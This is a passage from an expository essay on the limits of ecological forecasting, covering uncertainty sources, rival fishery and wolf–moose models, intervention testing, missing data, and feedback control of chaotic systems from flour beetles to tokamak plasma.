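| Parameters | 4–6% | 57% |
| Starting state | Under 3% | Under 0.1% |

The two columns differ because random errors in different half-hours largely cancel out in the total, while a wrong parameter shifts every half-hour in the same direction, so its effect accumulates. Improving the model would therefore help half-hourly forecasts most, but the first step towards a better 16-day total would be to improve the parameters.

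Few forecasters have made this calculation. *Increased adoption of best practices in ecological forecasting enables comparisons of forecastability* (Lewis, Woelmer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 178 papers with ecological forecasts of up to ten years, and only three of them split the uncertainty by source. Process error was the largest source in two, including Dietze's, and the starting state was the largest in the third. The shares in the table may be quite different for a fishery.

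### Which errors a better forecaster could reduce

A better forecaster can reduce errors in the starting state by combining a model with measurements. Without correction, the Falling Creek model had a typical error of 1.71°C near the surface, even when Thomas supplied the actual weather. Daily corrections from sensors cut the error in the model's estimate of the current temperature to 0.06°C, but the typical error 16 days ahead was still 1.62°C.

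A good starting state also helped less as forecasts reached further ahead. When Thomas withheld the previous week of sensor readings, the forecast score near the surface was about 0.2°C worse on the first day and less than 0.1°C worse after six days. Dietze expected starting errors to fade in most ecological systems. The survey that found chaos in at least a third of populations suggests there are many exceptions, where a better count of the starting population would improve forecasts for longer.

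Parameter estimates improve slowly with more data. Their error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. Dietze fitted the forest model to just 16 days of measurements, so more data could improve its estimates considerably. A more intelligent forecaster could achieve some of that improvement without new measurements by borrowing estimates from similar forests, as statisticians already do when data are scarce.

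After the third day, uncertainty in the weather forecast became the main source of uncertainty in the lake forecasts at Falling Creek. In summer, when warm water lay over cold, it accounted for more than half of the uncertainty near the surface, while process error remained the largest source near the bottom. A superintelligence could reduce the weather's share by forecasting the weather better, until it reached the limit of the atmosphere's predictability. Running a thousand different lake models on the same weather forecast would not reduce it because, as *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling* explains, averaging does not remove an error that all the models share.

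Process error is the hardest to judge because it mixes ignorance with chance. Dietze expects it to shrink as models improve and then level off, but nobody can say in advance at what level. Shukla and colleagues think most of the remaining uncertainty in their algal forecasts comes from missing information and the structure of the model. They had no frequent measurements of nitrogen or phosphorus, which algae need to grow, and the model did not use a forecast of the coming week's weather. Both gaps could be filled, but the researchers did not separate the effects of missing information and model structure from those of chance.

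The effect of chance births and deaths depends on the size of the population. Suppose each animal leaves one surviving offspring on average, but the number varies independently by chance from one animal to the next, so that some leave none and others leave several. The random change in a population of *N* animals is then about √*N* per generation, which is 10% for a hundred animals and 0.1% for a million. If the population is also chaotic and errors double each generation, a 10% disturbance grows to a 50% error in a little over two generations, while a 0.1% disturbance takes about nine.

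This is why chance births and deaths shortened the horizon so abruptly in Petchey and colleagues' Ricker experiment. A more intelligent forecaster would do no better unless it could predict individual births and deaths. That might be possible for a few dozen radio-tagged condors, but hardly for a million herring.

### When current models fail

The failure of many models is unreliable evidence that no model could succeed. In the lake competition, 19 temperature models failed to beat the historical average over 30 days, but ten others beat it with the same lakes, the same sensors and access to the same weather forecasts.

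The failures were also not fully independent. Six of the process-based models were versions of three lake models, and many of the statistical ones had the same basic structure with different inputs. When similar models fail together, the cause may be something they share.

A potential limit is better evidence, but it depends on the model that produced it. Wesselkamp and colleagues stress that none of their limits is the "true" one. The horizon will look too long if the model leaves out real noise, and too short if it treats an undiscovered mechanism as noise.

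Replicated experiments can give firmer evidence of a limit. Suppose a researcher sets up ten tanks of plankton that are identical by every available measurement, keeps them under the same conditions, and finds a month later that some have ten times as much algae as others. Anyone who has only the starting measurements must give the same forecast for all ten tanks, so even a superintelligence would be badly wrong about some of them. Gause's replicated predator and prey cultures often diverged quickly, which is evidence of this kind, though it is weaker because their starting numbers differed slightly. The limit applies only to forecasts made from those measurements, since a finer instrument might reveal how the tanks differed.

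Nobody can repeat a whole forest or fishery in this way, and forecasts over the periods that matter for managing them take a long time to check. Three-quarters of the papers that Lewis and colleagues reviewed forecast no more than a year ahead. Only 12% compared their forecasts with a simple baseline, and most of the papers that reported no accuracy were forecasting a year or more ahead. Few test results support either the claim that current models fail over a ten-year plan or the claim that a better model would succeed.

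## What has to be measured because it cannot be worked out

A record of past population counts usually fits more than one explanation, and those explanations can predict different futures. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning the evidence does not settle which theory is right. A more intelligent forecaster may think of more explanations and reject those that contradict known biology. But if two of them fit every observation so far, choosing between them requires a new observation of something for which their predictions differ.

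### Two models of one fishery

Suppose that boats have taken a million fish a year from a lake for decades, and that the stock has stayed near 37 million. Two models both assume that the lake can support 40 million fish. They differ in how much a stock of *N* million grows in a year, before fishing:

Model 1: 0.4*N*(1 − *N*/40)

Model 2: 0.133*N*(1 − *N*/40)(*N*/10 − 1)

The extra factor in model 2 describes fish that breed poorly when they are scarce, perhaps because they spawn in large shoals. In that model, a stock below 10 million shrinks even if nobody fishes. With a catch of a million a year, the stock settles at 37.3 million in model 1 and 37.0 million in model 2, a difference far too small for a fish survey to detect.

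The manager now considers raising the catch to three million a year.

| Years after the increase | Stock in model 1 (millions) | Stock in model 2 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 37 |
| 5 | 32 | 30 |
| 10 | 31 | 25 |
| 15 | 30 | 18 |
| 20 | 30 | 5 |

In model 1, the stock settles at 30 million and the larger catch can continue indefinitely. In model 2, the stock never grows by more than about two million a year, so a catch of three million eventually empties the lake. The decades of steady counts can't show which model is right, because they all come from stock sizes at which the models agree. Five years after the increase, the two predictions differ by only 6%, which a survey with a 10% error could easily miss. By year ten the difference is 18%, and the manager can still save the stock by going back to the old catch.

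A clever adviser would look for an easier test than ten years of heavy fishing. They could put a few fish in a pond and see how well they breed, or look up what happened in similar lakes after their fish populations crashed. Both options still depend on measurement, so intelligence makes the missing data easier to get but doesn't remove the need for it.

New data also have to be relevant to the decision. In the single-species fishery that Boettiger simulated, two imperfect models agreed about the unfished stock but implied different catches. The simulated manager started out 99% confident in the model that gave the better harvests and updated that confidence after each annual count. After one year, the manager switched to the other model, which forecast better but led to overfishing. When Boettiger gave the manager 42 models instead of two, learning from the counts still produced worse results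 than ignoring them.

### Counting wolves and counting kills

On Isle Royale, a 544-square-kilometre island in Lake Superior, wolves live mainly on moose. In *A physics-informed inverse modeling framework for Moose–Wolf dynamics*, Singh and Kumari (2026) fitted two rival models to 61 years of counts of both species. In one, the number of moose each wolf kills depends on the number of moose. In the other, it depends on the number of moose per wolf, because wolves get in each other's way.

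Both models explained about 90% of the variation in wolf numbers and 94% of the variation in moose. In the first model, the estimated number of moose at which a wolf kills at half its maximum rate ranged from about 560 to 5,500, depending on which years Singh and Kumari used. They describe this parameter as "not fixed by the data at all". Both models also let the moose growth rate and wolf death rate change over time, which makes it easier for them to fit the data.

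The two models give different predictions for the effect of adding wolves. With the average fitted parameters and 1,000 moose, increasing the wolves from 20 to 40 doubles the number of moose killed in the first model but raises it by only a fifth in the second. The difference matters in practice because people brought new wolves to the island in 2018 and 2019.

Researchers have estimated how many moose the wolves kill each year since 1971, and these estimates separate the models much better than the animal counts do. Singh and Kumari cite earlier work in which the kill estimates strongly favoured the second kind of model. Sixty years of counts had left the question open because they reflect the combined effect of births, predation and other deaths, whereas the kill estimates isolate predation.

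### When even the direction of an effect is unknown

Managers often want to know only whether an action will help or harm a species. On Hermite Island in Australia, managers planned to remove invasive cats and wanted to know how this would affect invasive rats, two native marsupials and a native bird. Cats eat birds, but they also eat rats, which eat eggs, so removing the cats could help or harm the bird.

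Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10% cut in cats raises bird numbers by 3% because fewer cats are hunting them. The cut also raises rat numbers by 8%, and each 1% rise in rats lowers bird numbers by 0.5% because rats eat their eggs. The net effect on the birds is 3 − 4 = −1%, so the cut harms them. If the 0.5% figure is really 0.3%, the net effect is 3 − 2.4 = +0.6% and the cut helps them, so a modest error in estimating the effect of rats reverses the advice.

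With more species, there are many more indirect paths to add up. Ecologists add them up using a table, or matrix, *A*, in which each entry is the direct effect of one species on the growth of another. The matrix −*A*⁻¹ gives the net effect, along all paths, of a small, sustained change in any species on every other.

In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis used this method to test how much predictions depend on the exact strengths of the direct effects. He counted a prediction as determined if its direction was the same in at least 95% of cases. According to Petchey and colleagues, many predictions did not meet this threshold because different plausible strengths gave opposite results.

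Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, found that with only about 25 interactions between pairs of species, a forecaster already needs very accurate estimates of their strengths. But even poor estimates gave more certainty on average than knowing only which species help or harm which others. Petchey and colleagues add that some effects can be determined despite the uncertainty, and that ecologists have predicted the results of some experiments well.

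Theory can also supply some of the missing numbers. An animal's size largely determines how fast it burns energy, which limits how much it can eat. In *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, Iles and Novak (2016) simulated food webs of up to 60 species in which body size set the strengths of the interactions. They added errors of up to a factor of ten to the estimated strengths and checked how often the predicted directions of change were still right. Webs with more species were harder to predict, as in earlier work, but webs with more links between species were easier. In such webs most interactions are weak and a few are strong, so a disturbance tends to die out along the longer paths.

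If real food webs follow these rules closely, a forecaster could weigh the animals instead of measuring every interaction. The simulated webs were built to follow the rules, so they can't show whether real ones do. A forecaster can also save effort by measuring selectively. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (2013) finds that some parts of a model food web need much more precise measurement than others, and gives a step-by-step method for identifying them.

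### 500 models for each jar

In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024), Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues tested these ideas on real organisms, using 110 laboratory microcosms, each with three to five species of ciliates counted daily by video for 19 days. For each microcosm, they fitted a standard model of interacting species to the counts and kept 500 sets of parameters that fitted about equally well.

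They then simulated a lasting reduction in one species and recorded what each of the 500 models predicted for the others. A prediction counted as unambiguous if at least 85% of the models agreed on whether a species would increase or decline. By that standard, 91% of the predictions were ambiguous. The type of relationship between two species, such as competition or predation, was clear for fewer than 1% of the pairs.

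The models also forecast poorly. When they used the first 18 days to forecast the nineteenth, none of the 50 best models for any microcosm came within 25% of the right number for every species. Assuming that the numbers would stay the same as on day 18 gave better forecasts.

Woodstock and Harris (2025) object in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions* that the test used too crude a model. In that model, a predator's catch rises in direct proportion to the amount of prey, whereas real predators get full and their prey hide. They point out that better models have passed expert review and informed decisions, including limits on the catch of small Atlantic fish that larger species eat. This is evidence that experts found the models useful, though a model can pass review and still predict badly.

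Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes‐Smith and colleagues (2025) replied in *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions* that they had also tried a more non-linear model and a penalty for overfitting, and neither helped. They accept that their paper does not discredit every ecosystem model, and that the equations may have been wrong for these organisms.

The model of a five-species microcosm has 35 parameters, which must be estimated from 95 counts. A superintelligence that understood ciliates better might find an equation with far fewer unknowns, and the same counts might then be enough. The experiment shows that a close fit to past counts is very weak evidence that a model will predict the result of an intervention, but it can't show how much of the model's failure better thinking would have fixed.

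### What it costs to learn the size of an effect

The most direct way to find out what an intervention does is to try it in some places and not in others. The amount of testing needed depends on how large the effect is compared with the population's ordinary ups and downs.

Suppose that closing a bay to trawling raises its fish stock by 10%, while stocks vary by about 30% from year to year for other reasons. One site observed for one year is a *site-year*. If the site-years are independent, the standard formula for the number needed with trawling, and again without it, is

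*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/10)² ≈ 141

The 1.96 keeps the risk of reporting an effect that does not exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The 2 is there because the open and closed bays both vary.

A better model can reduce the number of observations needed. If it explains three quarters of the variation, for example from water temperature and the previous year's spawning, only a quarter remains and the number falls to about 35.

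| True effect | Site-years per treatment | With a model that explains three quarters of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 | 9 |
| 10% | 141 | 35 |
| 5% | 565 | 141 |

Intelligence therefore lowers this barrier a good deal. A model that explained 90% of the variation would cut the 141 to 14. But some of the remaining variation comes from chance events that no model can explain, and building the model requires data, even if the data come from other bays.

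Monitoring more sites can substitute for monitoring over more years. Instead of watching one closed bay for 141 years, a manager could watch 14 closed bays for ten years, with the same number left open for comparison. A cold winter that affects every bay equally largely cancels out in the comparison. The substitution is imperfect because the ten years in one bay are not fully independent, since a bay with poor habitat will have fewer fish in all ten.

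Adding study sites does not shorten the time needed to observe a slow response. If a tree species takes twenty years to start producing seed, studying a thousand forests for five years will not show whether thinning leads the trees planted today to produce more seedlings.

The exchange fails altogether for a system with no equivalent elsewhere. There is only one Baltic Sea, so a manager who changes the whole of it can only compare the years before and after. Even with the good model, detecting a 10% effect would take about 35 years of data from each period. By then the climate would also have changed, so it would be hard to tell which change caused the difference.

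### Events that no record contains

In 1980 Isle Royale had 50 wolves, the most anyone has counted there. Two years later it had 14. Singh and Kumari attribute the crash mainly to an outbreak of canine parvovirus, which they left out of their models for lack of data.

Vets first identified this virus in dogs in 1978. A forecaster in 1975 with perfect counts of every wolf and moose, and a perfect understanding of how each affected the other, would still have had no record from which to predict it. An intelligent adviser might still have warned that a visitor's dog could bring a new disease to the island, and that such a disease could devastate a few dozen wolves. People could have acted on that warning by keeping dogs away, without knowing which virus the dogs may carry.

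The ecologist Daniel Doak and colleagues (2008) used the term *ecological surprises* for large, unexpected changes in a species' numbers caused by processes nobody had suspected. Most of the experienced field ecologists they surveyed had seen at least one. Doak and colleagues concluded that better statistical analysis would not easily reduce this kind of uncertainty, since an analysis can only account for the processes someone has included in it. A superintelligence would presumably think of more processes, but it would then have to estimate how likely each one was, often without a single past case to use as evidence.

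Beckage, Gross and Kauffman argue that ecosystems have low intrinsic predictability. Petchey and colleagues attribute three reasons to them: ecosystems are complex, a species' *niche* (the range of conditions in which it can live) is hard to specify, and organisms can create conditions that did not exist before, as beavers do when they turn a stream into a pond.

Ecologists usually infer a species' niche from where it lives now, which can make its response to a warming climate hard to predict. If a tree grows only where summers average below 20°C, it may be unable to survive warmer summers, or a competitor may exclude it from warmer places. Its current range would look the same in either case. Planting the tree somewhere warmer and weeding out its competitors would show which explanation is right, so this part of the argument about niches describes a gap in the data more than a permanent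 limit.

Evolution may be harder to deal with, because it changes the organisms while the forecaster is studying them. Michael Doebeli and Iaroslav Ispolatov showed that simulated evolution can be chaotic, particularly when many traits affect an organism's success at once. Petchey and colleagues conclude that, if real evolution is like this, ecosystems' responses to climate change are probably unpredictable in the long run. How long that is depends on the organism. Bacteria can evolve within a manager's planning period, whereas an oak forest will hardly evolve in thirty years, though its pests might.

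### Getting more out of the same records

Claims that a forecast needs more data have been badly wrong in meteorology, where neural networks learned to forecast from 40 years of records, although an old estimate said this would take 10³⁰ years. Several recent methods try to forecast other systems from limited data too, by using knowledge from outside the record.

A network trained on many other systems can sometimes forecast a new one from a short record. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024), Yuanzhao Zhang and William Gilpin gave Chronos, a general forecasting network, short stretches of data from 135 simulated chaotic systems it had not trained on. Its forecasts were competitive with those of networks trained on each system separately, especially when there was little training data. Even after its forecasts diverged from a system's exact path, they often reproduced the shape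 of the attractor. Panda, a later network from Gilpin's group, was trained only on simulated chaotic systems but could forecast real ones. These results weaken the claim that every new system needs its own long record, although growing errors still limit how far ahead the networks can forecast.

Trantas, Mensio and colleagues (2025), in *BioAnalyst*, applied the idea to wildlife. They trained a network on twenty years of monthly data for Europe, including climate, soil, vegetation and sightings of 28 species. The average Sørensen similarity between the predicted and observed lists of species was 0.31, on a scale from 0 (no species in common) to 1 (identical lists). At that score, if the network predicted ten species in a place and observers also recorded ten, only about three would be on both lists.

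BioAnalyst did much better on a second task, predicting where 500 plant species would appear in 2021 from sightings in 2017 to 2020. It scored 0.9964 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed sightings and false alarms. But Aurora, a similar network trained only on weather and climate data before this task, scored 0.9945 with a slightly smaller typical error, so the ecological training had added little. Without a comparison against a simple baseline, such as last year's map, we also can't tell how difficult the task was.

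In a third test, *Tabular Foundation Models as Emulators for Forecasting Terrestrial Ecosystem Dynamics*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN-3.5, a network trained on artificial tables of numbers but not on forests. They gave it examples from 3,036 sites in a detailed forest simulation and had it predict the simulation's results at other sites after 40 years. Its typical error in tree height was 1.62 metres, compared with 1.67 for the better of two networks built for the purpose, but it was 24% worse on vegetation mass.

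Wang and colleagues then asked the networks, which they had given only present-day examples, to make predictions for 2060 under low and high greenhouse gas emissions. Errors in height and vegetation mass became 2 to 12 times larger. Under high emissions, vegetation in the simulation gained 2.3 kilograms of carbon per square metre, while TabPFN-3.5 predicted a gain of 0.4 and the other two networks predicted losses. These errors were measured against a simulation, so they are weak evidence about real forests in 2060. But they suggest that broad training makes up for a short record much better than for a record that lacks the relevant conditions.

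In *Learning effective stochastic predator and prey dynamics across physical and biological systems*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that, for population data, "many different models may fit the same short record". They narrow the choice by favouring models that behave as ecologists expect. When both species are nearly gone, prey should increase and predators should decline, and after a small disturbance the two should return towards coexistence. On short records of algae and the tiny animals that eat them, and of two competing fish species, the method gave a consistently good balance between predicting the next change and reproducing the overall pattern of fluctuations.

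The added knowledge is useful only to the extent that the assumptions behind it are correct. Huang and colleagues say that theirs do not hold for all predators and prey. Small disturbances grow in a chaotic community, so a forecaster who prefers models in which disturbances fade could choose the wrong model.

In *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning*, Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi (2026) learn the equations from the data and let a few of their parameters change over time with the weather. They tested this on two simulated systems, on gases measured at industrial ponds, and on counts from Alberta, Canada, of cyanobacteria, which can make lake water toxic. The average error was below 6% for forecasts up to a month ahead, and the method beat two standard machine-learning methods on most of the datasets. A month's forecast is useful for deciding when to close a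 beach, but restoring a lake takes far longer.

### What nobody has measured

All of these methods need some existing records, and most species have hardly any. The survey of chaos in wild populations could use only about 4% of the series in its global database. In *Sampling biases shape our view of the natural world*, Alice Hughes and colleagues (2021) gathered 742 million sightings of about 375,000 species and found that they covered less than 7% of the globe. Coverage was especially poor in the tropics, high mountains and deep sea. In most groups of organisms, over half the records belonged to fewer than 2% of the species.

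The number of sightings also depends on how many people are looking. Trantas and colleagues warn that the declines BioAnalyst reproduces may partly reflect changes in how much people observed. If half as many birdwatchers visit a marsh, the number of reported herons may halve even though the number of herons there hasn't changed. A good analyst can correct for this if somebody recorded the number of visits. Otherwise, the record fits both fewer herons and fewer visits, and more computation can't distinguish between them.

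Cheap sensors are starting to fill some of these gaps. The AudioMoth, a small sound recorder introduced in 2018, cost about $43 to build. BirdNET, a neural network that identifies birds by their calls, could recognise 984 species in 2021, and later versions cover more than 6,000. If the trawling example had concerned woodland birds, recorders for its 282 site-years would cost around $12,000 at that price. Somebody would still have to apply the treatment at 141 of the sites and check that the number of calls rises and falls with the number of birds.

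Greater intelligence would probably help most with missing data here. It could design cheaper instruments, recognise more species from the same recording and choose the sites that best separate rival models. But microphones do not pick up soil fungi, and they do not improve on birdwatchers' counts of silent animals. They also record only from the day someone installs them. Pollen and algae preserved in lake mud can extend some records back by centuries, but most animals leave no such trace, and a thirty-year record of their numbers that begins in 2026 will not be complete until 2056.

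## Controlling a chaotic system without forecasting it far ahead

A pinball player who keeps catching the ball only has to predict its path until the next catch. Feedback control can work the same way on other chaotic systems, so a manager might be able to hold a fish stock steady for thirty years even if they can't forecast it that far ahead. Whether they can depends on how often they can measure and correct the stock, and how strong the corrections can be.

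### A remark attributed to von Neumann

The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control" in his book *Infinite in All Directions*, describing from memory a talk that the mathematician John von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. The words are often quoted as von Neumann's, but Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces them to Dyson's book. Von Neumann did have this ambition, and his funding application for the first computer weather forecasts listed weather modification as a possible result, according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022).

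As Dyson remembered von Neumann's plan, a computer would find where the atmosphere was unstable, and aircraft would release smoke there to absorb sunlight and change the air's temperature. Von Neumann expected this to be routine in the 1960s. Dyson thought the plan failed because von Neumann did not know about chaos. He argued that a small push usually moves a chaotic system from one unpredictable path to another that is just as unpredictable.

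That is a good objection to a single push, but a weaker one to a controller who measures the effect of each push before making the next.

### Balancing on an orbit that already exists

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small adjustments can be enough to control a chaotic system. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many *unstable periodic orbits*, paths that the system would repeat forever if it were exactly on them. Because these orbits are unstable, the system passes close to one, drifts away and later passes close to another. Once a useful orbit has been chosen, the controller waits for the system to come near it, then makes small changes to one parameter to keep it there.

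The logistic map, for example, replaces *x* with *rx*(1 − *x*) at each step, and is chaotic when *r* = 3.9. Its simplest periodic orbit is the fixed point *x*\* = 1 − 1/*r* ≈ 0.744, where the value repeats at every step.

1. Find how fast errors grow near the target. The slope of the map at the fixed point is 2 − *r* = −1.9, so a deviation of 0.001 becomes −0.0019 after one step. Left alone, it would reach about 0.1 in seven steps.
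2. Find how strongly the parameter moves the next value. Raising *r* by a small amount raises the next value by *x*\*(1 − *x*\*) ≈ 0.19 times that amount.
3. Let the map run until *x* happens to come close to 0.744.
4. If *x* is then 0.001 too high, raise *r* for one step by 1.9 × 0.001/0.19, or about 0.01. The two effects cancel.
5. Measure again, and repeat with whatever deviation is left.

Raising *r* from 3.9 to 3.91, a change of about a quarter of one percent, brings the next value within about 0.00001 of the fixed point, a hundred times closer than before.

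The controller does not need to know the map's equation. Ott and colleagues describe how to find the orbits and growth rates from a record of a single measured quantity. Before the end of 1990, experimenters had used the method on a physical chaotic system, a magnetised metal ribbon, and could switch it between two orbits at will. In *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended the method to systems with more variables.

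Noise affects control much less than it affects forecasting. A random disturbance of one part in a million per step limits a forecast of the fully chaotic logistic map to about 16 steps. If the controller in this example can change *r* by up to 0.01, it can cancel deviations of up to 0.001. It could therefore hold the map near 0.744 indefinitely against disturbances almost a thousand times larger than the one that limits the forecast, because each correction removes the last disturbance before it has grown.

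The controller has to correct often, though. If it can measure and act only once every five steps, disturbances accumulate in between, and in the worst case they add up to 26 times the size of a single one, so the largest disturbance it can tolerate falls from 0.001 to about 0.00004.

When noise is usually small but occasionally large, a big disturbance knocks the system off its target orbit. The system then wanders chaotically until it comes near that orbit again. Ott and colleagues saw this in simulations of a two-variable map, which stayed near its fixed point most of the time but sometimes burst away from it. The bursts were rarer when the noise was weaker.

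Using only small corrections also means a long wait before control can begin, because the system must first come close to the target by itself. When changes in *r* are limited to 0.01, the logistic map takes several hundred steps on average to come close enough, and a limit ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer. For the two-variable map, the formula that Ott and colleagues derived gives a wait about 15 times longer for the same reduction. Later researchers shortened the wait by steering the system towards the target as well as holding it there.

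The method's main restriction is that small corrections can hold a system only on orbits it already has. Holding the logistic map at 0.5 instead of 0.744 would require *r* = 2, which is a different system. Ott and colleagues still regard chaos as an advantage, because a chaotic system offers many orbits to choose from, while small changes to a system with one stable cycle only alter that cycle slightly. Keeping a fish stock at a size that none of its natural orbits includes would require much larger interventions.

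### The least a controller has to know

Each step near the fixed point stretches the controller's uncertainty about *x* by a factor of 1.9. New measurements must shrink the uncertainty by at least the same factor to keep it from growing. A *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and *R* bits can at best divide a range of possible values into 2^*R* equal parts. So 2^*R* must be at least 1.9, which means the controller needs at least log₂ 1.9 ≈ 0.93 bits per step.

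This is the simplest case of the *data-rate theorem*. Several groups of control theorists, including Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved different versions of it. For a linear system with several unstable directions, the minimum data rate is the sum of log₂ of all the growth factors greater than 1. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) extended the theorem to systems with random disturbances. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that, when the communication link is unreliable, each unstable direction needs its own reliable stream of information.

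The proof depends only on how many situations the controller can tell apart, not on how it chooses its response, so no controller can manage with less information, however intelligent it is.

The same growth factor means that long forecasts need a very precise starting value. Forecasting a thousand steps near the fixed point would require the starting value to about 930 more bits (some 280 decimal digits) than the accuracy wanted at the end, and noise would still ruin the forecast. A controller that holds the map there for a thousand steps also needs about 930 bits, but it can collect them one at a time with a crude instrument.

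Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that one bit of measurement per step is enough to stabilize a linear system with any growth factor from 1 up to but not including 2. If disturbances never exceed a known size, the controller only needs a signal showing whether the state is too high or too low. It then pushes the state back by a set amount, and the range in which the state could lie settles at a fixed width.

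For a growth factor of 1.9, extra information at first makes a large difference to how tightly the controller can hold the system.

| Bits per step | Largest deviation, as a multiple of the largest disturbance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 1 |

Even perfect measurement can't reduce the last figure below 1, because nobody can correct a disturbance before it has happened.

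To handle disturbances with no fixed maximum, Kostina and colleagues have the controller check now and then whether the state has left the expected range. If it has, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the state again. This method assumes the controller can then push as hard as necessary. If the growth factor is 1.9 and the largest possible push is one unit, the controller can never bring the system back once the deviation exceeds about 1.1 units.

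If an attempt to control a chaotic system fails, it can be repeated, because the system's bounded motion eventually brings it back near the target. Managers can't count on such a return once a fish stock has fallen below the size at which it can recover.

The theorem applies most directly to linear systems. For a non-linear system, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that the same formula, applied to the growth factors near an equilibrium, gives the minimum rate for holding the system there. Keeping the system within a broad range, or bringing it back from any state, has different minimum rates.

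### When force can replace information

A more general limit comes from Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is *n* bits for a system equally likely to be in any of 2ⁿ states. They proved that

reduction in entropy with feedback ≤ best reduction without measuring + information gained by measuring

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it. If the controller acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off. Looking gives the controller one bit of information, which it can use to make sure the switch ends up off, removing one bit of uncertainty.

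Strong interventions can replace measurement. A controller that could force the switch off would not need to observe it, and a manager who poisons every fish in a lake knows without counting that next year's stock will be zero. A pendulum will balance upside down with nobody watching it if its pivot vibrates fast enough, because the vibration makes small errors shrink instead of grow.

The small corrections in the 1990 method cannot reduce uncertainty about the system's state without measurement. Touchette and Lloyd apply their limit to the logistic map in the case where the map stays chaotic at every setting available to the controller. Any correction made without measuring then increases the uncertainty, so the controller must gain enough information at each step to offset at least the slowest growth in uncertainty that any setting allows.

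The cybernetician Ross Ashby had described a limit on the responses themselves. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

*V*(*D*) is the variety of disturbances, *V*(*R*) the variety of responses, *V*(*E*) the variety of outcomes that remains, and *K* the variety that the system absorbs on its own. On a logarithmic scale, 16 kinds of disturbance count as 4 bits and four possible responses as 2 bits. If each disturbance needs its own response and the system absorbs nothing, at least 2 bits of variety, or four outcomes, remain. A brilliant manager whose only tool is a catch limit will choose the best limit every year, but some disturbances require a tool the manager doesn't have. A superintelligence could invent new tools, but they would still have to be built and used.

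### Beetles in jars

The most direct test on living animals used flour beetles. These beetles eat their own eggs and pupae, so the current population size strongly affects how many of the next generation survive. Costantino, Desharnais and colleagues first had to make the beetle populations chaotic. In *Chaotic Dynamics in an Insect Population*, they set the adult death rate high and varied the rate at which new adults joined. The populations went from steady numbers to cycles and then to chaos, as their model had predicted.

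*Chaos and population control of insect outbreaks* (2001), by Desharnais, Costantino and colleagues, describes the same group's attempt to reduce the chaotic swings in beetle numbers. They used their model to find a *sensitive region*, a set of population states in which adding a few adults should damp later swings. Some populations received extra adults only when inside this region, others only when outside it, and a third group received none. The populations given adults inside the region settled at numbers well below the peaks of the other two groups.

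The result is convincing because the group that received its beetles at the wrong moments shows that the timing mattered, not just the extra insects. But a laboratory culture is unusually favourable, since the researchers already had a well-tested model of the species, they could count every beetle, and nothing could fly in from outside.

A manager without a good model may still be able to do something similar. Ecologists have simulated a scheme that uses only past population counts, and found that it prevented crashes in the Ricker model and outbreaks in a flour beetle model. It worked with few data and with noise, though real populations can behave in ways the simulations don't include.

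### Plasma in a magnetic field

Fusion researchers face an instability that grows far faster than any population does. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. A plasma with a tall cross-section performs better but is vertically unstable, so a small displacement up or down grows until the plasma hits the wall.

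In 2022 researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a neural network could control such a plasma. They trained it in a simulator by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries many actions and learns from a score. They then connected it to a real tokamak, where it adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The network held the plasma in several shapes, and at one point maintained two separate plasmas at once.

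At that speed, the controller needs to predict only a very short time ahead. If a displacement doubled every millisecond, it would grow by just 7% between corrections. The data-rate theorem implies that stabilizing that one direction would take at least a tenth of a bit per correction, or a thousand bits a second, which modern sensors can easily supply.

Some instabilities are easier to avoid than to stop. One is *tearing*, in which the magnetic field lines break and rejoin and the plasma can escape. In 2024 a team led from Princeton reported results on tearing from DIII-D, a large tokamak in San Diego. The team trained a model on earlier experiments to predict tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusted the heating and the shape of the plasma to keep the predicted risk low. Here a longer forecast did help, because the controller needed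 time to steer the plasma away from tearing.

Artificial intelligence clearly helped in both cases, but the machines already had fast sensors and powerful magnets, and their operators could repeat an experiment many times and learn from the failures.

### Steering simulated weather

People tried to change real storms before anyone had a theory of controlling chaos. In September 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft measured less energetic winds afterwards (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025, *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*). The United States then ran such experiments from 1962 to 1981 under Project Stormfury, but never confirmed a reliable effect.

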